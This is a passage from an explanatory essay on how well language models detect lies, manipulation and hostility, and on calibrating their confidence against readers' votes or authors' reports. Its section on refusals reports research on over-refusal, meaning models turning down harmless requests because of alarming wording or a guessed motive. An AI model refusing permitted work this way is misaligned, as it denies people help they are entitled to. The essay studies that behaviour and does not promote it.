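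Suppose only 2% of the messages the model reads in daily use are lies. Out of 1,000 messages, 20 are lies, and it catches 14 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 honest ones. Of the 210 messages it flags, only 14, or about 7%, are lies.

| For every 1,000 messages | 500 are lies | 20 are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 350 | 14 |
| Honest messages flagged | 100 | 196 |
| Accusations that are right | 78% | 7% |
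| Messages cleared that are honest | 73% | 99% |
| All verdicts that are right | 75% | 80% |

The detector separates lies from truths equally well in both columns. Its overall accuracy is slightly higher in the second, but calling every message honest would be right 98% of the time there.

If the developers tuned the model's confidence on the half-and-half test, it would learn to assign a 78% probability to its accusations, which would be perfectly calibrated for that test. In daily use, only 7% of those accusations would be right. Their Brier score would be about 0.57, compared with 0.06 if the model had assigned them 7%. The model would also be underconfident about the messages it cleared, giving them a 73% chance of being honest when the true figure was 99%.

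A developer who knows the real base rate can correct this without retraining the detector. The detector flags 70% of lies and 20% of honest messages, so an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. That raises the odds of a lie from 2 to 98 to 1 to 14, a probability of about 7%. For an accusation to be right even half the time, the ratio would have to be 49, so a detector that caught 70% of lies could flag no more than about 1.4% of honest messages.

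The 2% is an assumption, probably too low for the messages users choose to show a chatbot. If a fifth of those messages were lies, the accusation would be right 47% of the time. But the chatbot can't infer the rate of lying from a single message, and the calculation also assumes that honest people and liars write much as they did in the test.

Training on realistic proportions doesn't seem to solve the problem on its own. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of a collection belongs to one class, whether honest or deceptive, classifiers are right 83.6% of the time on average. Always choosing the larger class would be right 90% of the time.

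### Are the high scores real?

Many researchers report classifiers that detect lies far more accurately than people do, but Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that these classifiers have learned quirks of particular datasets. The best-known example is the collection of hotel reviews that Barkett and colleagues used. Researchers took its genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score well by telling travellers from crowdworkers. Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of the 289 reports they reviewed used these data.

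Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, point out that whether reviewers own the product can also affect the results of review studies. Someone who has never stayed at a hotel lacks details that a guest would have, whether or not they intend to deceive. In everyday life, though, people often lie about things they know well. The colleague who invents a postponed deadline knows the client, the project and the original date, and can supply as much detail as an honest person.

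Errors in the labels create further doubts. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In more than a third of the reports, the researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth but couldn't verify what they wrote. Loconte and colleagues estimate that these labels raise accuracy by about six percentage points compared with checkable statements, perhaps because lies and truths written on instruction differ more clearly than those in real life.

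In other collections, researchers inferred who had lied. For one widely used set of courtroom recordings, they relied on the evidence and the verdict. A model trained on those recordings could learn what makes a witness convincing to a court, which may have little to do with honesty. *DecepGPT* (2026), a detector that uses video and sound as well as words, scored 87.8% on them. But when its developers trained it on two other collections and tested it on a third, it averaged only 60.1% over the three possible combinations. The two figures come from different collections, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much of the detector's skill was specific to its training data.

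The evidence on the high scores is mixed. If classifiers had learned only quirks of their training data, their accuracy on new datasets should fall to about 50%. Loconte and colleagues estimate an average loss of only about five points, although some earlier classifiers did fall to chance, such as ones trained on deceptive opinions and tested on deceptive plans. The five-point estimate may understate the problem, because new datasets can share the flaws of old ones. But a cue that works in only one setting may still be real, because people may lie differently in insurance claims than in dating profiles. A detector built for claims could still be useful for claims.

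Loconte and colleagues conclude that accuracy has levelled off at 70% to 75% and that current research practices are unlikely to raise it. They note that methods in which people code statements by hand are about as accurate. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without further training, were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical classifiers, while smaller language models trained for the task were 3.5 points more accurate than those classifiers.

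An average over 25 years of research is weak evidence of a limit. The analysis of accuracy included large language models from only 12 reports, and the literature search ended with work from 2025, so it can't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do, especially after training on lies. It does show that newer methods had not brought a large improvement by then, so anyone who promises 90% accuracy should have to demonstrate it on new messages with checked labels.

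Such a demonstration would also need to cover the lies people usually tell. Nearly two-thirds of the reports dealt with invented accounts. In everyday life, people more often embed a lie in a mostly true account, and they also deceive by leaving something out. The colleague could write that the client "mentioned moving the deadline", which is true, and omit that she then decided against it. A model would need the rest of the conversation to notice the omission.

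## How accurately do models judge manipulation, hostility and harmful requests?

A message can be manipulative without containing a lie. Manipulation means influencing someone covertly or exploitatively, such as by hiding what one wants or playing on their guilt. Whether a message is manipulative depends more on what the writer knows and wants than on its words.

Suppose a woman tells a friend that she can't come to his party, and he replies, "It's fine, nobody cares about me anyway." If hardly anyone has accepted and he is openly giving her a reason to change her plans, he is trying to persuade her. If he is miserable and wants her to comfort him, he is pleading. But if he has a full guest list and has noticed that guilt usually changes her mind, he is manipulating her. A chatbot that sees only the message can't tell which of these he is doing, though she may know him well enough to.

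### Manipulation in film scripts

In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched film scripts for manipulative dialogue, and one of their key phrases was a shortened version of that line, "nobody cares about me". They collected 4,000 conversations between two characters, averaging six or seven turns each. Three students from a group of 17 labelled each conversation, and their agreement was moderate (0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). All three agreed on 2,915 conversations, and they labelled 69% of those manipulative.

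The labels are students' judgments of film excerpts, made without the rest of the story, and they can't be checked against what the characters intended. The definition they used is also broad enough to cover any use of language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit, which could include a sincere plea for forgiveness. Their list of 11 manipulation techniques includes "persuasion or seduction". A model that calls ordinary persuasion manipulative may therefore sometimes match the labels.

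When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the conversations were manipulative, it had a precision of 79% and a recall of 68%. Calling every conversation manipulative would have given a precision of 69% and perfect recall. It would also have been more accurate overall, at 69% against GPT-4 Turbo's 66%. By Bayes' rule, a label of "manipulative" from the model raised the odds of manipulation from about 2.2:1 to about 3.7:1, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

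GPT-4 Turbo flagged as manipulative 312 of the 899 conversations that all three students had judged free of manipulation, and the much smaller Llama-2-7B flagged 895. Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to mistake general nastiness, such as swearing, for manipulation.

The base rate made a large difference to how often a flag was right. While building the dataset, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo over the whole film collection, where manipulation is much rarer, and checked 1,378 of the conversations it flagged. They judged only 464 (34%) to be manipulative.

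GPT-4 Turbo did even worse when it had to name the technique. It found 88% of the conversations in which the students saw someone "playing the victim role", but the students saw this in only about one in 18 of the conversations it gave that label. The party message is the kind of text likely to get the same accusation.

### Newer tests of manipulation

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants have good reason to manipulate each other. Five students labelled each conversation, and their agreement (0.43) was somewhat lower than for the film scripts. GPT-4o had to name the manipulation techniques used, which is harder than answering yes or no. With a direct prompt, it had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.31.

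The researchers then tried a two-stage prompt. The model first listed what each person said and did, noting any mismatch between words and behaviour, and then inferred the speakers' attitudes from the list. Precision rose to 0.31 and recall fell to 0.20, so a larger share of the model's accusations were correct, but it missed more manipulation. Khanna and colleagues report that the F1 score improved to 0.37. That is higher than both precision and recall, which can't happen if all three scores are averaged the same way, so it's unclear how much the prompt helped.

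In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models on the film scripts, a set of courtroom exchanges and a new collection of unscripted conversations from web videos, which average about 80 words. The table shows the results for GPT-5 Chat on conversations set aside for testing. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

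| Source | Share manipulative | Precision | Recall | Harmless dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 69% | 72.9% | 96.0% | about 80% |
| Web videos | 70% | 72.6% | 94.5% | about 85% |
| Courtrooms | 61% | 93.5% | 45.7% | about 5% |

GPT-5 Chat flagged nearly every dialogue from films and videos as manipulative, harmless or not, but missed more than half of the manipulation in court. DeepSeek-R1 did much the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged fewer of the film and video dialogues, but still flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones, and it missed as much of the courtroom manipulation as DeepSeek-R1. The models may have missed more in court because hard questioning is normal there, so they didn't flag pressure that they would have flagged between friends. The developers of all three have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

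Gao and colleagues also trained small models to do better. They had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, write new conversations by recombining pairs of existing ones that shared a label. People checked 200 of these, and for 186 of them at least two of the three checkers thought the label still fitted. The larger model also wrote explanations of the right answers and criticisms of wrong ones. The criticisms were useful because it's hard to explain why a conversation is harmless except by listing what isn't in it. The small models learned from all of this material at first, and finally from the yes-or-no answers alone.

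The best of them on the web videos, Phi-3.5-Mini, reached a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 83.1%. It flagged 46 of 199 harmless conversations (23%). This clearly improves on GPT-5 Chat and shows that the texts contain more evidence than GPT-5 Chat used. But Phi-3.5-Mini, unlike GPT-5 Chat, had learned from labels by the same group of people who labeled the test conversations, so part of what it learned may be where those people draw the line between persuasion and manipulation.

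A 70% share of manipulative conversations is also far above normal. Gao and colleagues say that manipulation is rare in natural conversation, and they used key phrases and a language model to find likely examples among 102,000 dialogues. Suppose that 5% of the conversations users paste into a chatbot are manipulative. Based on the web-video results, a conversation flagged by GPT-5 Chat would have a less than 6% chance of being manipulative, and one flagged by the trained Phi model would have about a 16% chance. Both figures are probably too low, because the harmless conversations in the test contain suspicious phrases, which makes them harder than most to recognize as harmless. Even so, a "yes" from either model would not justify telling someone that a friend is manipulating them.

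### Offensive words and hostile intent

Offensive wording is different from hostile intent, although visible insults and swear words make hostility seem easier to recognise. In one widely used collection, three of five readers called the tweet "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" offensive, though the writer was evidently enthusiastic. The colleague who wrote "Fine. Do what you want." used no offensive words but might have been furious.

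Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested 12 models on that collection. Their prompt defined offensive language as expressions "intended to insult, harm, or belittle" people, but listed profanity and vulgar expressions as examples. A model that follows the examples will call the enthusiastic tweet offensive and match the majority label without judging what the author intended.

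Lu and colleagues report that four of the models did well on tweets with swearing (an average F1 of 0.84) and badly on sarcastic ones (0.55). They conclude that models cope with explicit markers but struggle when they have to use context. The gap may instead reflect base rates, because readers had judged 71% of the tweets with swearing in their sample offensive, but only 31% of the sarcastic ones. Calling every tweet with swearing offensive would have scored 0.83, so the models barely improved on a rule that requires no judgement. The same rule would have scored 0.47 on the sarcastic tweets, where the models beat it by a wider margin.

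One remedy is to judge a text's intent separately from its wording. The benchmark in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) does this by rating intent and aggression separately, so casual or non-standard language can be rough without counting as an attack.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to detect hate in texts that other language models wrote, so there is no intent to judge and the label can only describe the wording. The judge found 92% of the hateful texts, and 82% of the texts it flagged were hateful. It wrongly flagged 748 texts and missed 270 hateful ones. The judge therefore over-detects hate even when it only has to assess the words, and this tendency will carry over to judgements about authors if people treat hateful wording as proof of a hateful motive.

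### When readers disagree

Lu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 10,753 tweets, each labelled by five trained readers, so the results show how models behave when people disagree. In the table, accuracy is how often a model matched the majority of readers. The last column is the average squared gap between the share of GPT-4o's answers that were "offensive" and the share of readers who said so.

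| Readers who agreed | Tweets | Accuracy, average of six commercial models | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Confidence gap, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4,535 | 88.3% | 94.0% | 0.05 |
| Four of five | 3,156 | 71.9% | 80.7% | 0.13 |
| Three of five | 3,062 | 57.4% | 59.9% | 0.19 |

On the disputed tweets, GPT-4o did about as well as one of the five readers. A reader picked at random from the five agrees with the majority 60% of the time when they split three to two and 80% when they split four to one, and GPT-4o's accuracy was almost exactly the same. Lu and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as a sign that models can't resolve subjective cases, but no model could do much better unless it could predict which side would win a narrow vote. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (2025) also finds, in five collections with about 220,000 labels, that models generally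 match a group of readers better when its members agree with each other.

The models tended to err towards calling disputed tweets offensive. When three of the five readers thought a tweet was inoffensive, the models agreed with them only 46% of the time on average.

The confidence results are more worrying. Lu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question five times, varying how randomly the model chose its answer, and counting how often it answered "offensive". Putting every disputed tweet at 50% would have given a gap of 0.01, because the share of readers who found a tweet offensive was always 40% or 60%. A model that never varied its answer and matched the majority 60% of the time would have had a gap of 0.24. GPT-4o's gap was 0.19, much closer to the figure for a model that never varied its answer.

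This way of measuring confidence exaggerates it somewhat. At the lowest setting, a model always gives its most probable answer, even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the alternative. A model that assigned "offensive" a probability of 60% would answer "offensive" about 75% of the time across the five settings. But if a model's probabilities matched the shares of readers who gave each answer, its gap on the disputed tweets would be only about 0.06, so the method can't explain most of GPT-4o's overconfidence. GPT-4o might still have expressed more doubt if asked for a percentage.

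On the disputed tweets, agreement between models fell much further than each model's agreement with itself. The models' repeated answers still agreed at 0.75 or better, where 0 is chance, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 agreed with each other at only 0.28. A user who asked one chatbot about such a tweet several times would probably get the same firm answer each time, but another chatbot might give the opposite answer just as firmly.

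### Refusals that rest on a guess

Chatbots also judge the motives of the people who use them. Someone who asks how to find a person's home address may be an old friend, a lawyer's assistant or a stalker. A model that refuses because the user might be a stalker is acting on a guess about motive, even if its reply says nothing about the user. Other refusals don't depend on a guess about motive, because some information is so dangerous that the developer doesn't want the model to give it to anyone.

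When a model turns down a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues published an early test for it, XSTest, in 2024. Over-refusal can come from different mistakes, which a single refusal rate doesn't distinguish. For example, a model that refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a process has misunderstood the word "kill", while one that refuses to help the old friend has understood the question but misjudged who is asking.

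Such rates also depend heavily on the questions. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, point out that fixed tests stop distinguishing between models once most of them pass. They look instead for requests that a given model handles correctly about half the time, and place models and requests on a common scale:

P(correct response) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the difficulty of the request. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. For over-refusal, a request at that point is a harmless one that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, although the evidence about the user hasn't changed. A model could score almost perfectly on an old list of questions and still be this inconsistent on many slightly harder requests.

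### The same request with different motives

To separate request from motive, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, wrote 45 neutral requests and gave each one a harmless and a malicious background. For example, a user who asks for classic jokes is either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes to use against certain groups. GPT-4o drafted the pairs, and the researchers kept only those whose motives were clear to at least five of six human judges.

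The researchers gave the requests to nine models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no background, a harmless background or a malicious one. The models often helped when the motive was harmless and refused in various ways when it was malicious. The researchers also tried 440 requests from another collection that look harmful but are harmless in context. The stated motive still affected how the models refused these, but they refused more of them overall, so alarming wording apparently makes refusal more likely even when the user has explained it.

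The experiment shows that models use a stated motive, but it does not show that they can infer an unstated one. The wording within each pair is identical, so without the background the wording has a likelihood ratio of one, and no reader could tell the two users apart. Real users also rarely announce malicious motives, and a harmless explanation may be false.

Zheng and colleagues also had 480 people in the United States play the part of these users and rate the replies. The type of reply affected the ratings far more than the motive did, and the researchers conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals rather than on detecting intent. They also say that accurate detection would still add a lot by directing refusals at the right people, because participants playing malicious users reacted worse to a refusal than those playing harmless ones. However, these ratings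 measure how users feel, and developers don't need to avoid disappointing malicious users.

### What developers tell models to assume

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should treat users whose motives are unknown. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, includes the default "Assume best intentions from the user or developer". The defaults apply only where they are consistent with firmer rules, one of which forbids providing information hazards, so a model can assume good intentions and still refuse. The 2025 version of the Spec adds that models should work to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details, which gives them a better basis for responding than an assumption.

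Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also warns against needlessly assuming bad intent and against judging a request harmful because of superficial features. But it says Claude must refuse serious help with making chemical or biological weapons even if the user is probably asking for a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research, because the risk of inadvertently helping a malicious person is too high. In effect, Claude has to consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message, because it can't tell them apart and its answer would go to all of them.

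Considering everyone who might send a message means using a base rate. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people ask a general chatbot the same question about dangerous doses of a medicine. If 100 of them intend to harm themselves or someone else, the probability that any one of them intends harm is 1%. If the chatbot serves only hospital staff, perhaps one in 10,000 people asking that question intends harm, which lowers the probability to 0.01%.

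Anthropic gives Claude this kind of instruction for medical questions. Claude should be more willing to answer if the business deploying it says it works with intensive-care teams, and more cautious if the business says users may be emotionally vulnerable. Each statement changes which group the user probably belongs to, though neither describes the particular person typing.

Users' claims about themselves can then change the estimate. If harmless users of the general chatbot mention a medical job twice as often as dangerous users do, the mention has a likelihood ratio of one half for harmful intent and lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.5%. The mention can't lower the probability much further, because anyone can type "I'm a nurse". A business can instruct Claude to treat everyone as an anonymous member of the public whatever they say about themselves, which in effect sets the ratio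 to one, so the mention doesn't change the estimate.

For most requests, assuming good intentions and using a base rate lead to the same answer, because nearly everyone who asks is harmless. But someone who assumes good intentions ignores the small chance of malice, and so needs a separate rule for dangerous information. Using a base rate takes that chance into account, which makes it possible to refuse a request while believing that the person who made it is probably honest. How likely harm must be to justify a refusal is a separate question, which depends on how bad it would be to help a malicious person or refuse a harmless one.

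Anthropic can estimate such base rates better than Claude can, because it can see patterns that individual conversations may not reveal. Anthropic gives this as one reason Claude should follow its more specific guidelines.

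## What should a model's confidence be checked against?

The tests of manipulation and hostility scored models against readers' opinions, while most of the tests of tone and sarcasm compared readers' answers with what the writers said they had meant. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so whether its confidence is too high depends on what counts as a right answer.

One possible standard is the author's own report, and another is the view of the majority of readers. A third is the label distribution, meaning the shares of readers who choose each interpretation. Suppose a model reads "Fine. Do what you want." and says there is a 70% chance that it is hostile. The figure means something different under each standard:

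- **Author's report.** Of every 100 authors whose messages get this figure, about 70 would say that they had meant to be hostile.
- **Majority of readers.** For about 70 of every 100 such messages, more than half of the readers would choose "hostile".
- **Label distribution.** About 70% of the people who read this particular message would call it hostile. With enough readers, researchers can check this on a single message.

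### How each standard can fail

The author has the best evidence about his own motives, but he may not share it. A man who meant to hurt a colleague has an obvious reason to say he was joking. If someone asks him months later, he may have forgotten his motive and may infer it from how the quarrel ended.

He may also be wrong about himself. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead give explanations that sound plausible. In one of their studies, people compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason. This casts more doubt on "I was short with her because of the deadline" than on "I wanted to end the discussion", which describes an intention and not its cause.

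Such errors don't cancel out if most are in the same direction. Suppose 60 of 100 authors were hostile and a quarter of those 60 deny it. Only 45 report hostility, so a model that correctly estimates 60% looks overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A majority vote has a different weakness. It treats a message that 51% of readers find hostile the same as one that all of them do. Full agreement can be rare. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most readers had judged to be cyberbullying. All five readers agreed on how severe the bullying was for only 4.1% of the comments.

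The verdict can also depend on who is on the panel. If 60% of readers would call a message hostile, the majority of a random panel of five will disagree with them about one time in three. Larger panels would be more consistent, but even a unanimous audience can be wrong about what the author meant. The author of the tweet thanking a writer for an entertaining book signing would still have meant it sarcastically even if every reader had thought it sincere.

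The label distribution preserves the disagreement, but estimating it takes many readers. If 60% of all readers would choose a label, the share in a random sample of five is typically off by about 22 points, and in a sample of 100 by about five. The estimate also depends on which readers the researchers ask. Bisharat and colleagues tested models on a collection of possibly ironic texts that recorded each reader's gender. Predictions of the distribution matched both men's and women's judgements better than predictions of the majority view did. The gap in accuracy between men and women remained, because the model gave one distribution per text and couldn't show that the two groups read it differently.

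Neither reader standard measures what the author felt or meant, and Li and colleagues found that outside readers judged this poorly.

### One message, three scores

Suppose ten people in the office read the colleague's message. Six call it hostile and four don't. The colleague says, truthfully, that he meant no hostility. Three models put the probability of hostility at 100%, 60% and 10%. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is the average of each answer's scores against the ten individual readers.

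| Stated probability of hostility | Author's report: not hostile | Majority of readers: hostile | All ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Which answer scores better depends on the standard. The model that gave 100% confidence gets a perfect score when checked against the majority's answer and the worst possible score when checked against the author's.

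The answer of 60% exactly matches the share of readers who see hostility, but it still scores 0.24 against them. That 0.24 is the p(1 − p) term of the formula in the first section, with p as that share. It comes from the readers' disagreement with each other, so no answer can reduce it. The rest of each score is the model's error, which is 0.16, 0 and 0.25 for the three answers.

The answer of 10% does best in the author's column partly because this author happened not to be hostile. Suppose that readers split six to four on each of 100 messages, and that 20 of the authors were hostile. Answering 10% every time would average 0.17, 60% would average 0.32 and 100% would average 0.80. The best answer would be 20%, averaging 0.16. The share of readers who see hostility is evidence about the author, but it isn't the probability that he was hostile.

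When most outsiders read one of the tweets that writers labelled themselves as sarcastic, its writer had meant it that way 55% of the time. To be calibrated on such tweets, a model would have needed to be nearly 100% confident of sarcasm if researchers checked it against the majority's reading, but about 55% confident if they checked it against the writers' labels.

### Certainty about a split vote

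Researchers often treat the majority label as the truth. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes the usual measures of calibration misleading.

Suppose a program predicts exactly how people would vote on every message, and it is tested on messages that each split readers 60 to 40. It gives the majority's answer every time, with 60% confidence. If the majority's answer counts as correct, the program is right 100% of the time, so its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.40. A program that gave the same answers with 100% confidence would have an error of zero.

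Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their data came from a collection of about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 votes on each. Its creators had chosen the pairs because earlier readers disagreed about them. A predictor that matched the votes perfectly had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, had a lower error of 0.14, even though its probabilities were on average 0.26 away from the votes on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance).

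They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by adjusting a single number. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, which is almost perfect by that measure. But the average distance from the votes fell only to 0.22, and fewer individual predictions matched the votes closely than before.

Baan and colleagues recommend comparing a model's probabilities with readers' votes on each item instead. They propose separate measures for the whole distribution, the order in which readers rank the answers, and the amount of disagreement. The last two detect different faults. If 60% of readers call a message hostile and the rest say it isn't, a model that gives "hostile" a 40% probability has the right amount of doubt but ranks the answers in the wrong order, while one that gives it 95% ranks them correctly but has too little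 doubt.

The title of their paper slightly overstates the argument. Calibration error against the majority is a sensible measure of how well a model predicts what the majority will say, since someone who knew all the votes would make that prediction with 100% confidence. The mistake is to treat it as a measure of how well the model represents people's uncertainty.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep the measure but check each answer against that of a randomly chosen reader. When readers split 60–40, a calibrated model is therefore 60% confident in the majority's answer. They also show that correcting a model against the wrong standard can do harm. In a simulated dataset, readers agreed on two groups of items and split 70–30 on a third. Temperature scaling against majority labels cut the model's calibration error against the majority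 from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against a random reader from 6.3% to 9.6%.

Checking against a random reader isn't enough by itself either, because a model can pass by giving the same well-chosen figure for every message. Tao and colleagues also use the Brier score against the full distribution, which would expose this.

### Should a model be unsure whenever people disagree?

Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, challenge the intuitive assumption that the messages people disagree about are the ones a model should find hard to judge. They trained 29 small language models to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and repeated the work with texts that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral.

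One study compared two measures of human disagreement with nine signs that an item is hard for models, such as how evenly a model spreads its probabilities and how late in training it learns the answer. The strongest correlation was 0.44, and on one dataset some were close to zero. The models often agreed overwhelmingly with each other about items that divided people. But they made more mistakes on those items, so disagreement between people is still a useful warning that a model may be wrong.

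Most of these models had learned from majority labels, which reward certainty, and the researchers hadn't tuned each one for its task. Training on the readers' actual votes for the texts about sentiment raised most of the correlations, but none exceeded 0.23. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that better models might come closer.

More recent models don't necessarily express more doubt where people disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings for each of 498 requests. No correlation was larger than 0.14 in either direction. The only statistically significant correlations were positive, so those models were slightly more confident about the requests people disagreed on more.

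Another reason to keep disagreement and uncertainty about motives apart is that some readers know the writer better than others. Ten strangers may disagree about what a colleague meant by "Fine. Do what you want." because they know nothing about him, while someone who has worked with him for years can be justifiably sure. A model that is 95% confident in one reading of a message that splits readers 60 to 40 is certainly overconfident about how people would take it, but only authors' reports can show whether 95% is too high for what the writer meant.

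### Can models reproduce the disagreement?

The right check depends partly on how researchers get a distribution of answers from a model. They can ask the model the same question many times and count its answers, ask it what share of people would give each answer, or train it on real votes.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted the emotion labels that four models gave to 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had already labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", and the sample deliberately included many comments on which they completely disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each labelled every comment 40 times, at four settings that varied how random their answers were.

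The distance between the models' answers and the human readers' answers was 0.45 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The models' answers varied a little more on comments that divided people, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24. A version of RoBERTa trained on the same collection did better, with a distance of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47. It had learned how these readers used the labels, and it may have seen some of the test comments in training.

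The models came closest to people on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and did badly on approval and realisation, which readers usually have to infer from context. Three of the four also chose "disapproval" much more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. Part of that excess probably comes from the method, because the researchers scaled the human labels for each comment to add up to 100%, but the published rates for GPT-5.4-mini add up to about 157%, apparently because it often named several emotions.

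Repeated answers may also be a poor way to measure a model's doubt. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities inside Llama 3 as it listed the emotions in a text. The model tended to put nearly all its probability on one label at a time, and larger or further trained versions did so more strongly. When it named another emotion on one set of tweets, it passed over its previous second choice 48% to 69% of the time, depending on the version. The probabilities behind its first answer therefore showed little about how much weight it gave the alternatives.

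Models predict how people's labels will divide more accurately when asked for the proportion directly than when asked repeatedly for a single label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), by Ni, Fan and colleagues, tested 60 combinations of model size, type of reasoning, prompt and method on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers either asked a model ten times for the most likely human label or asked it once what proportion of people would choose a label. The stated proportion was closer to the real one in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on items that split people sharply. Repeated answers predicted the majority view better.

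Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek's R1 models, which learned to reason at length through training on problems with checkable answers. On the sharply split items, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons. The harm appears smaller in the averages across the five datasets. When the prompt gave no worked examples, the reasoning models missed the human share by about 25 percentage points, compared with about 21 for ordinary models told to think step by step and about 26 for ordinary models not told to.

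These errors are all large. The minority's share on the sharply split items was always between a third and a half, so someone who answered "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. The models did worse because they weren't told that the researchers had picked items people disagreed on, so they often predicted too much agreement.

Ni and colleagues read a sample of 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the labelling instructions the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, may encourage that assumption. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later reasoning models may have learned from a wider range of tasks.

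The third approach is to train a model on real readers' votes, as Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They used two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and three collections of texts in which several people had labelled each text for sarcasm, positive or negative emotion, or offensiveness. The models gave a label, a reason and a confidence between 50% and 100%. During training, the models received a higher reward the closer their confidence came to the share of readers who chose each label. The table shows the average gap between the model's probability and the readers' share, in percentage points.

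| Model and task | Untrained | Trained on majority labels | Trained on readers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, sarcasm | 42 | 22 | 15 |
| Qwen3, emotion | 24 | 25 | 15 |
| Qwen3, offensiveness | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1, sarcasm | 39 | 31 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, emotion | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, offensiveness | 32 | 24 | 17 |

Higher accuracy doesn't always bring a model's confidence closer to readers' votes. The clearest example is Qwen3 on emotion, where training on majority labels raised accuracy from 77% to 83% but left the model's confidence slightly further from the votes. Training on the votes themselves reduced that gap on all three tasks without any loss of accuracy.

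The skill transferred only partly. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 on offensiveness and tested it on sarcasm, the gap was 26 points, compared with 42 for the untrained model. But the correlation between its probabilities and the readers' votes was 0.35, almost the same as before training. Its accuracy was 75%, about what it would have scored by calling every text sincere. It had apparently learned to give less extreme answers and to say "sarcastic" less often, more than it had learned which texts divide people.

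### When the author isn't sure

An author's report can be qualified or uncertain. The colleague might say he was a bit annoyed, or that he isn't sure whether he wanted the recipient to notice. In that case, it may be right for a model to match the author's own uncertainty.

Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tested whether eight models could forecast other people's uncertainty. They used video conversations between strangers, negotiations over camping supplies, and conversations with a booking service. The strangers had rated how much they liked each other, and the negotiators had rated how satisfied they were with the deal. For the booking conversations, outsiders had estimated the customer's satisfaction. Sicilia and Alikhani converted each rating into a probability, such as how certain one stranger was of liking the other more than chance would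 predict, and asked the models to guess it.

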